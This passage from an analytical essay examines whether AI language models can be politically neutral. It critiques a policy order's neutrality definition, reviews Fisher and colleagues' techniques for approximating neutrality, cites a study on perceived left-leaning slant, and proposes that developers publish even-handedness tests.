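A more basic problem is that the definition of neutrality depends on what developers intend. Suppose a developer trains a model on web text and it comes out leaning left, as OLMo 3 did. If the developer leaves it alone, nobody has intentionally encoded a political judgment, but rebalancing the data to make the model more neutral is a deliberate decision about how much space each side deserves. Read literally, the definition gives a developer who rebalances the data more to explain than one who doesn't, even if the rebalanced model treats Republicans and Democrats more equally.

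The exception for judgments that users can readily find fits better with the argument from situated knowledge, because it allows a model to reflect a position if the developer states it. But the order also reflects a position. People who see diversity programs as an ideology will regard a model without those programs' assumptions as closer to neutral, while people who see equal inclusion as a basic requirement of fairness will regard the same model as having an ideology built in. The order's principles of truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict, because if one party denies a well-established fact, a truthful answer will match its opponents' view.

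### Approximate neutrality

If every model has a standpoint, neutrality can still mean treating particular sides equally in a particular task, though it cannot mean having no position. Jillian Fisher and colleagues defend an aim of this kind in their 2025 paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It*. They think full neutrality is impossible because political views enter through the training data, the system's design and the way people use it. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so a developer who can't achieve it completely can still get closer.

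Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques. In a single answer, the model can refuse to discuss a political question, avoid taking a side, set out several reasonable views, or be open about its slant. Other techniques apply to a whole system, such as holding all political views to the same rule or disclosing how the system works. The last technique depends on a market where people could choose among models with different leanings.

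Each technique has a drawback. Refusing to answer doesn't help a voter who wants to know where the candidates stand. A model that sets out reasonable views needs a way to determine which views are reasonable. If people can choose among openly partisan models, many may choose one that matches their existing views.

Even if there is no neutral point, a model can come closer to treating two political positions equally. Suppose one version of a model writes three careful paragraphs for gun control and a few bullet points against it, and the next version writes three careful paragraphs for each side. The second version treats the two sides more equally, and people on both sides can check this by reading the answers. The comparison doesn't show whether the model is fair to people who want a third policy, or whether either essay is right.

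There is some evidence that people with opposing politics can agree about such improvements. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Because Democrats also saw the slant, the complaint can't be dismissed as Republican partisanship. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. But trust doesn't measure accuracy, and people might simply prefer a bland answer that offends nobody.

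Ceron and colleagues argue that real neutrality is impossible because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean promoting Nazism. This is a good reason not to treat every opinion equally, but a developer can keep a model from writing Nazi propaganda and still have it help supporters of higher and lower taxes equally well.

The main reason to want approximate neutrality is that disclosure protects users poorly. The experiments on slanted models and warning labels suggest that disclosing a popular model's lean may do little to stop it from moving many of its users in the same direction. Reducing the lean would protect even the users who never read the disclosure.

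A developer can aim for even-handedness without claiming to have no standpoint. Anthropic could report that Claude gives nearly equal help to both sides in 150 mostly American controversies, name the people who chose them, and explain which opinions they left out. A voter in Nigeria would then know that the test reveals little about how Claude handles Nigerian politics, and an American socialist could ask the company to add a third side.
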